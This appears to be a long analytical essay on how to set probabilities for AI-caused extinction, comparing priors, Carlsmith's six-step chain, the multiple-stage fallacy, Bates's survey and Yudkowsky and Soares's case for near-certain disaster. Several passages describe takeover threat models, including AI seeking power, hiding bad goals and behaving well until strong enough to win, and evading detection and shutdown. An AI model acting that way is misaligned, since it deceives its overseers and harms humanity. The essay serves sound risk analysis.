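Kaas wrote his reply for LessWrong, a discussion site, with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on preventing disaster from AI and so had an interest in the answer. He accepts Karnofsky's basic point and illustrates it with a simple example. An invention has a 50% chance of a modest benefit, worth 1, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an enormous one, worth 100. Otherwise it is worthless. An analysis of the invention gives the right answer half the time and a random one of the three answers the rest of the time. It is therefore four times as likely to give the answer "enormous" if the benefit is enormous as if it isn't. If it gives that answer, the probability of an enormous benefit rises only to about 0.04%, and this possibility still contributes less than a tenth as much expected value as the modest one.

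Kaas also concedes that an intuitive adjustment may be better than acting on an explicit estimate, that independent lines of evidence help, and that organisations probably overestimate their own effectiveness. He says no one has to support the first charity that gives a high enough estimate of its effectiveness.

Kaas denies that reasonable shrinkage is strong enough to make work on extinction a bad use of money. In Karnofsky's normal prior, a value ten standard deviations out is about 10²² times less probable than one at the centre. Kaas suggests imagining a magical coin that always lands heads if a vast future is at stake and people can protect it, and is otherwise fair. If 40 heads in a row would persuade someone that such a future is at stake and can be protected, their prior can't have been much below one in a trillion. He adds that people overcome tiny priors all the time, for instance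 when they recognise an acquaintance in a foreign country.

The coin example is a good test for somebody who claims to have an absurdly low prior. The acquaintance example is less helpful, because seeing a familiar face is extremely strong evidence, far stronger than any argument about future AI. Much of Kaas's remaining case depends on the stakes. A donation that might protect billions of people can be worthwhile even if the estimate behind it is probably wrong, but high stakes don't make extinction more likely.

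His warning about counting a prior twice does apply to probabilities. Karnofsky's formula assumes a raw measurement, but people who publish a risk estimate have usually mixed in some scepticism already, as Hinton did. In the illustration, an argument with an error of 1 left the centre at 0.3%. If a second sceptic treated that figure as a new measurement and shrank it towards the same prior with equal weights, it would fall to 0.06% without any new evidence.

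### Valuable donations and probable events

Karnofsky's prior was about the expected value of an action, as a well-informed person would judge it, and not about how often extraordinary things happen. Some readers took him to mean that people should lower uncertain probabilities, which Karnofsky (2014) rejected as "highly flawed" in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. For example, several of a naive investor's hundred investments might bring enormous gains even if each was a bad bet when it was made.

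He also rejected the opposite mistake, in which people feel too unsure to assign a probability below one in a million, multiply that figure by 10⁵⁰ future lives, and conclude that a donation is overwhelmingly valuable. He had long considered preventing global catastrophes a promising cause, and thought that taking precautions against the most threatening risks was a sound rule even without precise estimates.

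The log-odds illustration uses Karnofsky's formula for a purpose he didn't endorse. The formula works for any noisy measurement, but his reasons for a low prior don't apply to the probability of a catastrophe. He doubted that a donor would often find an opportunity vastly better than all the others, partly because other donors are looking too. A danger can be very probable even if donations against it are poor value, because money may do little to reduce it.

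Shulman's "Charity Doomsday Argument" shows how sharply the two kinds of prior can diverge. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, then some past efforts, such as tracking asteroids, were immensely valuable. Under a normal prior, practically no charity is immensely valuable. It follows that humanity almost certainly has no such future, perhaps because it soon dies out. Shulman offered this as a reason to reject the prior, but it also shows that strong scepticism about charities can imply a high risk of extinction.

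### Christiano's limit on the number of great dangers

Paul Christiano has a separate reason for starting with a low estimate, based on the dangers themselves. In a conversation with AI Impacts that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised, he argued that few things can each remove 10% of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. A 10% risk of extinction removes roughly that much. Ten independent dangers of this size would leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the value, and fifty would leave about 0.5%. If the future has high expected value, most of the things a person could name can't be that destructive. Christiano added that people will obviously try to build AI that does what they want.

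He didn't put a number on this, but we can. Suppose at least half of the future's value survives all such dangers. Six would leave 53% and seven would leave 48%, so there can be at most six. If somebody lists 1,000 new developments, one chosen at random has at most a 0.6% chance of being one of these dangers.

The calculation assumes that the future's expected value isn't already close to zero. One commenter on Rohin Shah's summary imagined ten "death stars", each very likely to destroy the Earth. The arithmetic doesn't rule them out, but they would leave almost no expected value. Planning for the futures that can still go well may be good advice, as a defender could argue, because people's efforts matter most there, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

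Another commenter pointed out that several dangers might each be enough to ruin the future. If AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war were each certain to do so, preventing only one would add nothing to the future's value. By that measure, none of them would reduce that value by 10%, though all three would be deadly. The limit therefore applies most clearly to dangers that act independently.

It is also much weaker for a technology that people have already singled out as unusual. Suppose six of the 1,000 developments are dangerous, and a test such as "could outperform people at almost everything" picks out five of them along with ten harmless ones. A development that passes the test then has a 5 in 15 chance of being dangerous, up from 0.6%. Christiano's limit allows this, because five dangers of that size would still leave 59% of the future's value.

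These figures are invented, and the result depends on how well the test tracks danger. If a technology stands out only because someone produced an alarming estimate of it, the optimiser's curse applies and our probability should stay close to the low prior. AI stands out for a better reason, because companies are trying to make it exceed human abilities, but this doesn't establish how much more dangerous it is than other technologies. Christiano himself moved away from his starting point. He guessed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which he said makes it "one of the worst things".

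## Whether a strong claim should start at a very low probability

Christiano's limit applies only to great dangers. David Thorstad argues more generally that almost any strong claim about the distant future should start at a very low probability. He made this argument in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, aimed at longtermists, who think that improving the very long-term future should be one of humanity's main priorities. One claim he doubts is that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term.

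### Thorstad's objection to 1%

Thorstad says that these claims are implausible before anyone argues for them, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change that. In Bayesian terms, the prior is low and the Bayes factor is close to 1, so the posterior is about as low as the prior. He wants longtermists to answer with better evidence, but complains that they often reply that the claim surely deserves some modest probability, such as 1%, and that this is enough because the stakes are so high. He calls this the nontrivial probability gambit. For example, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes an estimate of 10⁵² happy future people, supposes it has a 0.01% chance of being right, and still expects 10⁴⁸ people.

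Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can argue this way. Pascal's Wager holds that even a small chance of a God who rewards belief infinitely is reason enough to believe. Critics have long replied that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes belief. Thorstad similarly imagines the "time of carols", a future in which everybody sits tied up, listening to endless Christmas carols. A longtermist could answer by naming a happier future, but then a critic could name another miserable one, and so on. They can settle the dispute only by arguing about which futures are more plausible.

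He also points out that mutually exclusive claims can't all have sizeable probabilities, so a universal minimum of 1% is incoherent. The average probability of a million such claims can't exceed one in a million. Thorstad concludes that the default probability of a strong claim about the long-term future is negligible. He would put the probability of the time of carols below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That figure is hard to take literally, since Kaas's magical coin would have to land heads about 332 times in a row to raise it to an even chance, but Thorstad's argument doesn't need a probability that low.

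Finally, each use of the gambit lowers a project's expected value. Giving a claim a 1% chance divides that value by 100, so a project that seems ten billion times as good as its rivals loses its whole advantage after five such claims. Thorstad thinks longtermists might get away with the gambit once, but he warns against using it twice in a week.

This last objection is sound if the claims are independent and the project needs all of them to be true. But it concerns the value of a project, and most of the claims are about how many people will live in the far future or how ethics works. AI could cause extinction this century whether or not 10⁵² people would otherwise have lived.

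### A claim in four parts

Thorstad's main example is the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad says that the versions behind very high estimates of the future's value often make four claims:

1. Existential risk is very high now, for example 10–20% this century.
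2. It will fall quickly and dramatically within a few centuries.
3. The risk per century will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
4. It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

He doubts that all four together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. How far the risk must fall depends on how long humanity is supposed to survive. If the risk is 20% a century now, a fall of four orders of magnitude would leave 0.002% a century, and humanity would have about an 82% chance of lasting another million years. But even a fall of five orders is far too small for a billion years, because a steady risk of 0.0002% a century would leave a survival chance of only about 1 in 500 million.

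The probability of the whole hypothesis is the probability of the first part, times the probability of the second if the first is true, and so on. If each of the four parts gets 5%, the result is about 1 in 160,000. But the later parts may all be true or all be false together. In a comment on an online summary of Thorstad's earlier paper on the subject, Carl Shulman described how a surviving civilisation might become permanently safe by detecting and sterilising dangerous germs everywhere, spreading into space, and using AI to enforce arms treaties for billions of years. He thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach some such state. If reaching it would make the last three parts true at once, a person who gives the first part 5% and reaching that state 50% should give the whole hypothesis 2.5%, which is 4,000 times the earlier figure.

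Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questioned several routes to safety. He observed that people who call today's risk high usually blame new technology, and that future technology will be even more powerful. He doubted that humanity would become wise enough to cope. Uniting all countries, for instance, would give the largest ones at most about twenty times as many people to protect, so he thought it could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to them. Settling other planets would mostly protect against natural disasters, which make up very little of the risk on Ord's estimates. He thought the best argument was that richer societies would spend more on safety, but replied that technology causes most of the risk and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send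 them towards it.

These are good reasons not to assume that safety will follow automatically. But in a footnote Thorstad set aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, saying it raised too many questions for one paper. Shulman relies partly on that argument, so the paper doesn't show that his route to safety is improbable.

### Chappell's reply

One of the people Thorstad accused of the gambit was the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, had criticised the 2022 paper for calling the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and drawing conclusions about what matters from that. His point was about how expected value works. Suppose a safety project is worth 1 if one model of the future is correct and a million if another is. Someone who is 99% confident in the first model should value the project at:

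0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001

Raising that confidence to 99.9% still leaves a value of about 1,001. The person would have to be 99.9999% sure to bring it down to 2. Chappell therefore argued that to dismiss the high-stakes model, a critic would have to show either that it is vanishingly unlikely, rather than just unlikely, or that some equally credible model has stakes just as high in the other direction.

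In a comment under Thorstad's post, Chappell said that his numbers were illustrations for readers who already had the same or similar priors, and that he had not been trying to show that the hypothesis deserves 1%. In a footnote to his original post, he allows people to give a claim a vanishingly low probability if they sincerely think it warranted, and he says that this is how he dismisses Pascal's mugger. He doesn't find the time of carols remotely as credible as the time of perils.

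Chappell adds that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and some of Thorstad's own assumptions look extreme to him. In *X-risk agnosticism*, he objects that Thorstad seems to rule out settling other stars within the next 2,000 years, and says he couldn't be so confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries ahead. He thinks whoever wants to change the other side's mind has to offer some argument, but he calls it stacking the deck when either side treats its own prior as correct until the other produces an extensive one.

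Chappell and Thorstad are mostly answering different questions. Chappell is right that a claim can matter even if it is probably false. Thorstad asks whether this claim is probable enough to matter, and he is right that the arithmetic of expected value can't settle that. Thorstad misdescribes Chappell's post when he says its main move was to assign a probability without evidence. But Chappell did write there that the hypothesis "can (and should)" affect our judgements of expected value, which is true only if its probability isn't negligible. He offers little support for that condition beyond his judgement that the hypothesis is credible.

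Thorstad later said he had called the arguments inconclusive to let readers choose their own probabilities, because he hadn't given adequate grounds for one. That is reasonable for a paper, but it leaves the size of the prior open. Another commenter said he would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000.

### Who has the burden of proof

Thorstad's complaint that the claim lacks evidence also matters less than the complaint that it is initially implausible. A lack of evidence leaves a claim at its prior, so a person who started at 5% and another who started at 1 in 10,000 should both stay where they are. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about how implausible the claim is at the start, and saying that the burden of proof lies with the other side doesn't help to measure that.

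The idea of a burden of proof still has some basis, because a claim that fits very few possible futures, such as "Everyone will listen to carols forever", should usually start at a lower probability than its denial, which fits all the others. But a claim can be alarming without being specific. "Some large earthquake will strike a city this century" would be terrible news and is almost certainly true. People who ask for extraordinary evidence don't always distinguish alarming claims from specific ones.

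### How the answer depends on the list

Which side looks overconfident can also depend on the question asked. A commenter on Chappell's post imagined two people, A and B, who give the time of perils hypothesis probabilities of 10% and 10⁻²⁰ respectively. B sounds wildly overconfident. But suppose both are asked for the chance that humanity dies out in the 50th century if it survives until then. B might say 1 in 1,000, whereas A, who thinks the danger may well have ended by then, seems committed to a tiny figure and sounds overconfident instead.

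The commenter later withdrew the example. The expected length of the future will still be enormous if the risk falls gradually, in proportion to 1/N in the Nth century, rather than becoming tiny so soon. Laplace's rule gives such a decline. After 2,000 centuries of survival, it puts the chance of surviving another million at 2,001/1,002,001, or about 0.2%. So a very long future doesn't require an extraordinary assumption, at least for someone who starts with Laplace's low estimate of the present risk.

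The same difficulty affects any attempt to find a default by listing the possible outcomes and giving each the same probability. Suppose a person knows nothing about AI except that extinction is one possible outcome. If they list two outcomes, extinction and no extinction, extinction gets 50%. If they instead list ten, including AI research stalling, governments halting it, AI turning out as manageable as electricity, a small group using AI to seize power, and extinction, then extinction gets 10%. If they then divide each of the other nine into 111 more detailed versions, for instance by date and country, the list has 1,000 outcomes and extinction gets 0.1%.

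| Outcomes on the list | Starting probability of extinction from AI | After evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

The person learned nothing between the first row and the last. The probability of extinction fell to 0.1% only because the person divided every outcome except extinction. Dividing extinction into 111 versions too would give 1,110 outcomes, 111 of them fatal, and the probability of extinction would return to 10%. That doesn't make 10% correct, because the original ten outcomes were arbitrary as well.

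Thorstad's point about exclusive claims is true of every list here, but it limits only the probability of each individual item. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, yet the chance that an even-numbered ticket wins is 50%. Before we use the length of a list to argue that extinction is improbable, we need to know whether extinction corresponds to one item on the list or to many.

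In one such dispute, a commenter on the summary of Thorstad's paper listed four views of existential risk: it isn't high now; it has always been high; it has recently become high and will stay high; or it has recently become high and will fall again. The commenter rejected the first as ignoring the evidence, and the second because humanity could hardly have survived so long. The commenter saw no reason to give the fourth, the time of perils, a probability below 10% without strong arguments for the third.

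Another commenter replied by listing ways risk might change over time. If it follows a steady trend, swings slowly up and down, or jumps only rarely, then a high risk now will usually stay high for a long time. The first commenter called the omission of swings a pretty large mistake and conceded that a prior alone might justify one to three nines of confidence against the time of perils (a probability between 10% and 0.1%), but still thought five or more nines unreasonable. The concession seems about right, because two people with sensible lists of possibilities had moved the answer by a factor of a hundred without any new facts about technology.

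Chappell's own method has the same problem. In *X-risk agnosticism* he spreads his confidence over several ways of estimating the risk of a global existential catastrophe this century, such as humanity's record of survival, the views of experts, and the arguments about each danger. He arrives at a range of 0.1% to 5% and leans towards 1%, though he calls the numbers basically made-up. If one of four approaches gives a risk of 10% and the other three give almost none, weighting them equally gives 2.5%. But if someone counts 99 versions of the reassuring approaches separately, equal weights give 0.1%. The method is a sensible protection against trusting one model too much, but a person still has to judge how much weight each model deserves, and can't do that by counting models.

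### Detail and breadth

Some comparisons don't depend on the list at all. Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable, because every future that fits the detailed claim also fits the plain one. Adding an alternative can never make it less probable:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≥ P(A)

The claim that a particular company's AI will kill everyone with an engineered virus in 2041 might deserve a probability of 1 in 100,000 at most. But someone could write 10,000 such stories by combining 20 developers, 50 years and 10 methods. No two of them can both be true, so if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance that one of them comes true is 10%. So even if a sceptic is right to dismiss each story, the overall danger may be too large to dismiss.

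The number of stories, however, proves nothing by itself, because the total also depends on how probable each story is. They add up to 10% only because each was given a probability of 1 in 100,000. At one in a billion each, the total would be 1 in 100,000.

### Whether "AI causes extinction" is narrow or broad

The case for calling it narrow begins with the outcome. Everyone has to die, including people on remote islands and in bunkers, and AI has to be the cause. Many bad futures would not count, such as one where AI leaves humanity powerless but alive, or kills billions and then breaks down. The claim also requires that nothing else changes the course of AI first. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* lists several things that might, including a terrible pandemic, a world war that cuts off money for research, and a breakthrough in nanotechnology. Its author admits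 making these up and says many more would be easy to invent.

This reassuring argument repeats the earlier mistake, because a long list of possible interruptions doesn't show that one is likely. A war might also only delay dangerous AI or make governments more reckless in building it. The point about survivors is much better, and it explains why the alignment researcher interviewed by AI Impacts thought extinction much less likely than permanent disempowerment.

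The claim is arguably broad because it leaves almost everything else open, including who builds the AI, what the AI is trying to do, and how and when people die. It may even include people using an obedient AI to make a weapon. It also doesn't require anyone to have a peculiar motive. The time of carols requires somebody to want compulsory carols for all time, whereas companies are already trying to build AI that outperforms people, and a disaster could follow if they fail to control it. In this respect, the claim is more like "an even-numbered ticket wins" than a claim that one particular ticket wins.

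Both descriptions are partly right, because the claim is broad about causes and narrow about the result. Having many possible causes raises the probability, but never above the probability of a condition they all require. Suppose that AI can cause extinction only if it no longer needs human workers, and that there is a 5% chance of such AI this century. Suppose also that such AI would create 50 independent routes to extinction, each with a 2% chance. The probability that at least one leads to extinction would then be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, which makes the overall risk 3.2%. Doubling the number of routes raises the overall risk only to 4.3%, and no number of routes can raise it above 5%.

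A sceptic can therefore make a stronger case by looking for requirements that every route to extinction shares than by counting alternative futures. To justify a starting probability of one in a billion, they would need a requirement with about that chance of being met, or several whose joint probability is about that low. The extremity of extinction as an outcome does not show that such requirements exist.

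## Multiplying steps, and the case for very high probabilities

One way to argue that the risk from AI is low is to list the conditions a catastrophe would require and show that they are unlikely to all hold. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known list of this kind, although he wrote it to explain why he was worried.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways their makers didn't intend, people will lose control of them, and the result will be an existential catastrophe, though not necessarily extinction. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and have an accurate picture of what power would do for them. Carlsmith splits this scenario into six steps, gives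 each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies them.

His employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, asked other people for their figures, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects them. A group of superforecasters answered the same questions in 2023. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with theirs and with those of two reviewers who disagreed sharply, Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

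| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
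| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **All six multiplied** | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that skip a step, such as one caused by systems somebody built out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. He never claimed much precision. When he used high and low values for the steps, he got results from 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". A reader who now treats the first step as certain would get 8% from his other five.

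Seven of the twelve reviewers gave overall figures between 0.4% and 12%. The lowest figure was Thorstad's, at 1 in 5 million, and the highest was Nate Soares's, at more than 77%. Thorstad's is so low because he gave 0.1% for the third step and 0.5% for the fifth. With Carlsmith's 40% for both steps, Thorstad's estimate would be 0.7%, which is 32,000 times higher. He wanted a better argument that AI would seek power at all, and doubted that people would lose control permanently. Those are fair reasons to go below 40%, but a gap in someone else's argument can't justify 0.1%, which means being 99.9% sure that safe systems won't be much harder to build.

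### When a chain gives too low an answer

A step can sound likely and still lower the total a good deal:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 60% | 5% |

Splitting the steps into smaller ones shouldn't change the result. One step at 60% is equivalent to two at about 77%. But a person who answers 60% to each of twelve smaller questions will end up at 0.2%.

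In a Facebook post from early 2016, Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time of Yudkowsky's post, Trump had passed four of them. Two more at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

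Yudkowsky blames three habits for the overly low estimates people get by multiplying steps. People judge each step by how things look today, instead of assuming the earlier steps have already happened. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid high probabilities such as 95%, so multiplying enough steps makes any outcome look improbable.

The failure to imagine the earlier steps can matter a great deal. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is almost three times as high:

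0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Trouble at one step is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes trouble at the next step more likely. Someone who allowed for this would put the steps at 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to 36.5%.

Leaving out other routes also lowers the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two of them:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI transforms the economy, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are bad, and p₄ that people can't correct it even though its goals seemed good. With all four at 50%, the two routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, so omitting the smaller one would leave out a third of the total risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also has a separate term for outcomes without a sudden catastrophe, such as people gradually and permanently losing power. Carlsmith accepts that multiplying his six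 steps gives only a lower bound, even for the risk from power-seeking AI. One reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, got 30% from the six steps but 35–40% for existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

Multiplication itself is still valid, since every uncertain condition that a disaster really needs makes it less likely. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain of probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he *had* made every step conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes because he knew of only one good one. He also asked, reasonably, to see how such estimates usually turn out before anybody called them a fallacy. Silver's forecast is one famous miss, chosen after Trump's success had become clear, so we can't use it to judge how often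 the method gives probabilities that are too low. A commenter on the post recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament had used the method all the time.

Carlsmith adds that guessing the final probability directly can hide conditions that a chain would bring out. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three steps instead of six:

65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 5%

The match isn't very reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The superforecasters provide a better test. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they gave the whole chain 1%, five times the product of their answers for the individual steps. Kokotajlo's overall figure is also higher than the product of his probabilities for the steps. Yudkowsky would expect both gaps to be in this direction. However, the superforecasters' figures are medians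 for separate questions, so multiplying them may give a number that no individual forecaster believes.

### How Bates got 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist, thought estimates from chains of steps were too *high*. His essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% if people build AGI. It won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views on AI. However, the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries, as Schukraft (2023) noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

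Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, using six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%. He then picked one person's answer to each step at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The geometric mean of the 5,000 results was 1.6%.

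The results are lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth step that is certain can't raise that figure.

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. It is close to the ordinary (arithmetic) mean if the numbers are similar, but far below it if they differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose there are equal chances that the risk is 0.1% and that it is 20%:

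Arithmetic mean: (0.1% + 20%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

Geometric mean: √(0.1% × 20%) ≈ 1.4%

Decisions should be based on the 10% figure. If there were 1,000 worlds at each level of risk, catastrophe would strike one of the safer worlds and 200 of the others, or 201 out of 2,000. People who don't know which kind of world they live in therefore face a 10% risk, and a precaution that removed it would be worth up to 10% of what they stand to lose. If they used 1.4% instead, they would turn down some precautions worth several times their cost.

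Taking the geometric mean of probabilities can also give results that don't add up to 100%. In the same example, the chances of avoiding catastrophe are 99.9% and 80%, and their geometric mean is 89%. Adding the 1.4% chance of catastrophe gives less than 91%, though one outcome or the other must happen. Bates avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability, but in this example that still gives only a 1.6% chance of catastrophe.

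Critics questioned the choice of average in comments on an online version of the essay. Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for combining forecasts, and that he cared more about the spread of results than about any single figure. The geometric mean can be a good way to combine several people's noisy estimates of the same thing, but Bates describes his results as worlds we might be living in, which calls for the arithmetic mean, about 9.6%.

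Another critic objected to mixing different people's answers. If an optimist gives each of six steps 10% and a pessimist gives each 99%, multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing the answer for each step at random from either person lowers the average to 2.6%, because most draws combine the pessimist's view of some steps with the optimist's view of others. Yet people who expect one safeguard to fail may well expect the next to fail too, and for good reason.

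Bates accepted that related steps could undermine his method, though he found only modest correlations in his survey. He also worked out what happens if each person's answers stay together:

| How the six answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the arithmetic mean, and switching to the geometric mean then divides the result by six. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the risk by itself, because if the steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, however much people disagree.

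Bates is more convincing when he says that an average can hide a great deal. The risk could well be below 3% even if it averages 10%, because a small chance of a very high risk can raise the average. Finding out which situation we are in is therefore valuable. In his model, the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

### The argument for near-certain disaster

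Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Developers train an AI until it does well on their tests, but they don't write its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good results. Evolution similarly favoured ancestors who had many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, and a superintelligent AI pursuing one would have little reason to spare people who were in the way. It might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, so people might discover the mistake too late to fix it.

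On this view, Carlsmith's chain is backwards, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Soares made this argument in his review. He gave an 85% probability that such systems are possible by 2070, 95% that safe ones are much harder to build, and 95% that deploying unsafe ones ends in catastrophe. These multiply to 77%. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also suspected that Carlsmith's framing biased people towards low estimates. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

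If survival, rather than disaster, needs six things and each has a 60% chance, humanity has a 5% chance of surviving. The same six moderate answers that gave a 5% risk of disaster now give 95%. A pessimist who reasons this way can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy, by forgetting that one success makes the next more likely or by leaving out other ways to survive. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the related danger of inflating an outcome's probability by listing many routes to it.

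### What near-certainty requires of every safe route

We can test the high estimates by listing the ways disaster might not happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

1. Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
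4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI with the goal of doing so.

Disaster requires all four routes to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier routes have failed. In the table, every route has the same chance of working.

| Chance that each route works | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |
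| 5% | 81% |
| 1.3% | 95% |
| 0.25% | 99% |

Someone can be quite pessimistic about every route, giving each only a 10% chance, and still be well short of 95%. To reach 95%, they must give the routes an average chance of about 1.3%. If any one route has more than a 5% chance, the total can't reach 95%.

A reply to Cappelen and colleagues points out that the four stories may not cover every safe future. For example, there might be many powerful AI systems that keep one another in check. Adding a fifth route with a 10% chance would lower the estimate from 66% to 59%. A chain that leaves out routes to survival therefore overestimates the danger. Carlsmith's chain has the opposite problem, because it leaves out routes to disaster.

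Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is easier to defend than an unconditional 95%, because it applies only if somebody builds superintelligent AI. By then, technical barriers and a ban have failed. The two remaining routes to avoiding disaster could each have a 2.5% chance, and disaster would still be 95% likely. But a forecast of what will happen has to include the chance that nobody builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for that outcome, and the online resources that MIRI, Soares's institute, published with the book include a draft treaty. If such a treaty had a 10% chance of working permanently, the overall probability of disaster couldn't be above 90%.

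The remaining routes might fail for the same reason. If people can't tell what goals an AI has, they will struggle both to give it good ones and to spot bad ones. That supports the pessimists, but their confidence then depends heavily on the assumption that an AI's goals will stay hidden. Suppose disaster is 99% likely if the goals of advanced AI stay hidden and 10% likely if researchers learn to read them. Someone who is 90% sure that the goals will stay hidden should put the probability of disaster at about 90%. To reach 95%, they would have to be more than 95% sure.

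The book's arguments don't seem strong enough for that. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an online critique, objects that the book relies on the comparison with evolution without addressing how evolution differs from AI training, though a commenter suggests that the fuller arguments may be in the online resources. One obvious difference is that developers can test a system, look inside it and train it again, whereas evolution had no aim and involved no checking of results. The claim that most possible goals would be fatal for humanity doesn't help either, because training doesn't pick a goal at random, just as engineers don't pick at random from the possible arrangements of aircraft parts, most of which can't fly.

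According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Near-certainty of disaster requires confidence in the worst answer to all three. Someone who is 90% confident in the worst answer to each, given the others, should put the probability of disaster at only 73%. To reach 95%, they would need more than 98% confidence in each.

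Pessimists have a good reply to the comparison with aircraft. Engineers learned from crashes, but humanity might not survive its first AI disaster. Much of the disagreement is about whether smaller AI failures will come first, giving people a chance to learn. Carlsmith expected a good number of them before anything very serious. Soares thinks AI would pass quickly from being too weak to do great damage to being too strong to stop, and that people would probably respond badly to any warnings they got. He may be right, but the history of technology includes both ignored warnings and effective responses. Anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that useful warnings and a competent response will prevent disaster can't consistently put the probability of disaster at 95%.

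## Whether evidence available before the event can move the prior

Humanity's survival so far can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous, because pessimists who expect disaster only from much more powerful AI were as confident as sceptics that humanity would survive until now.

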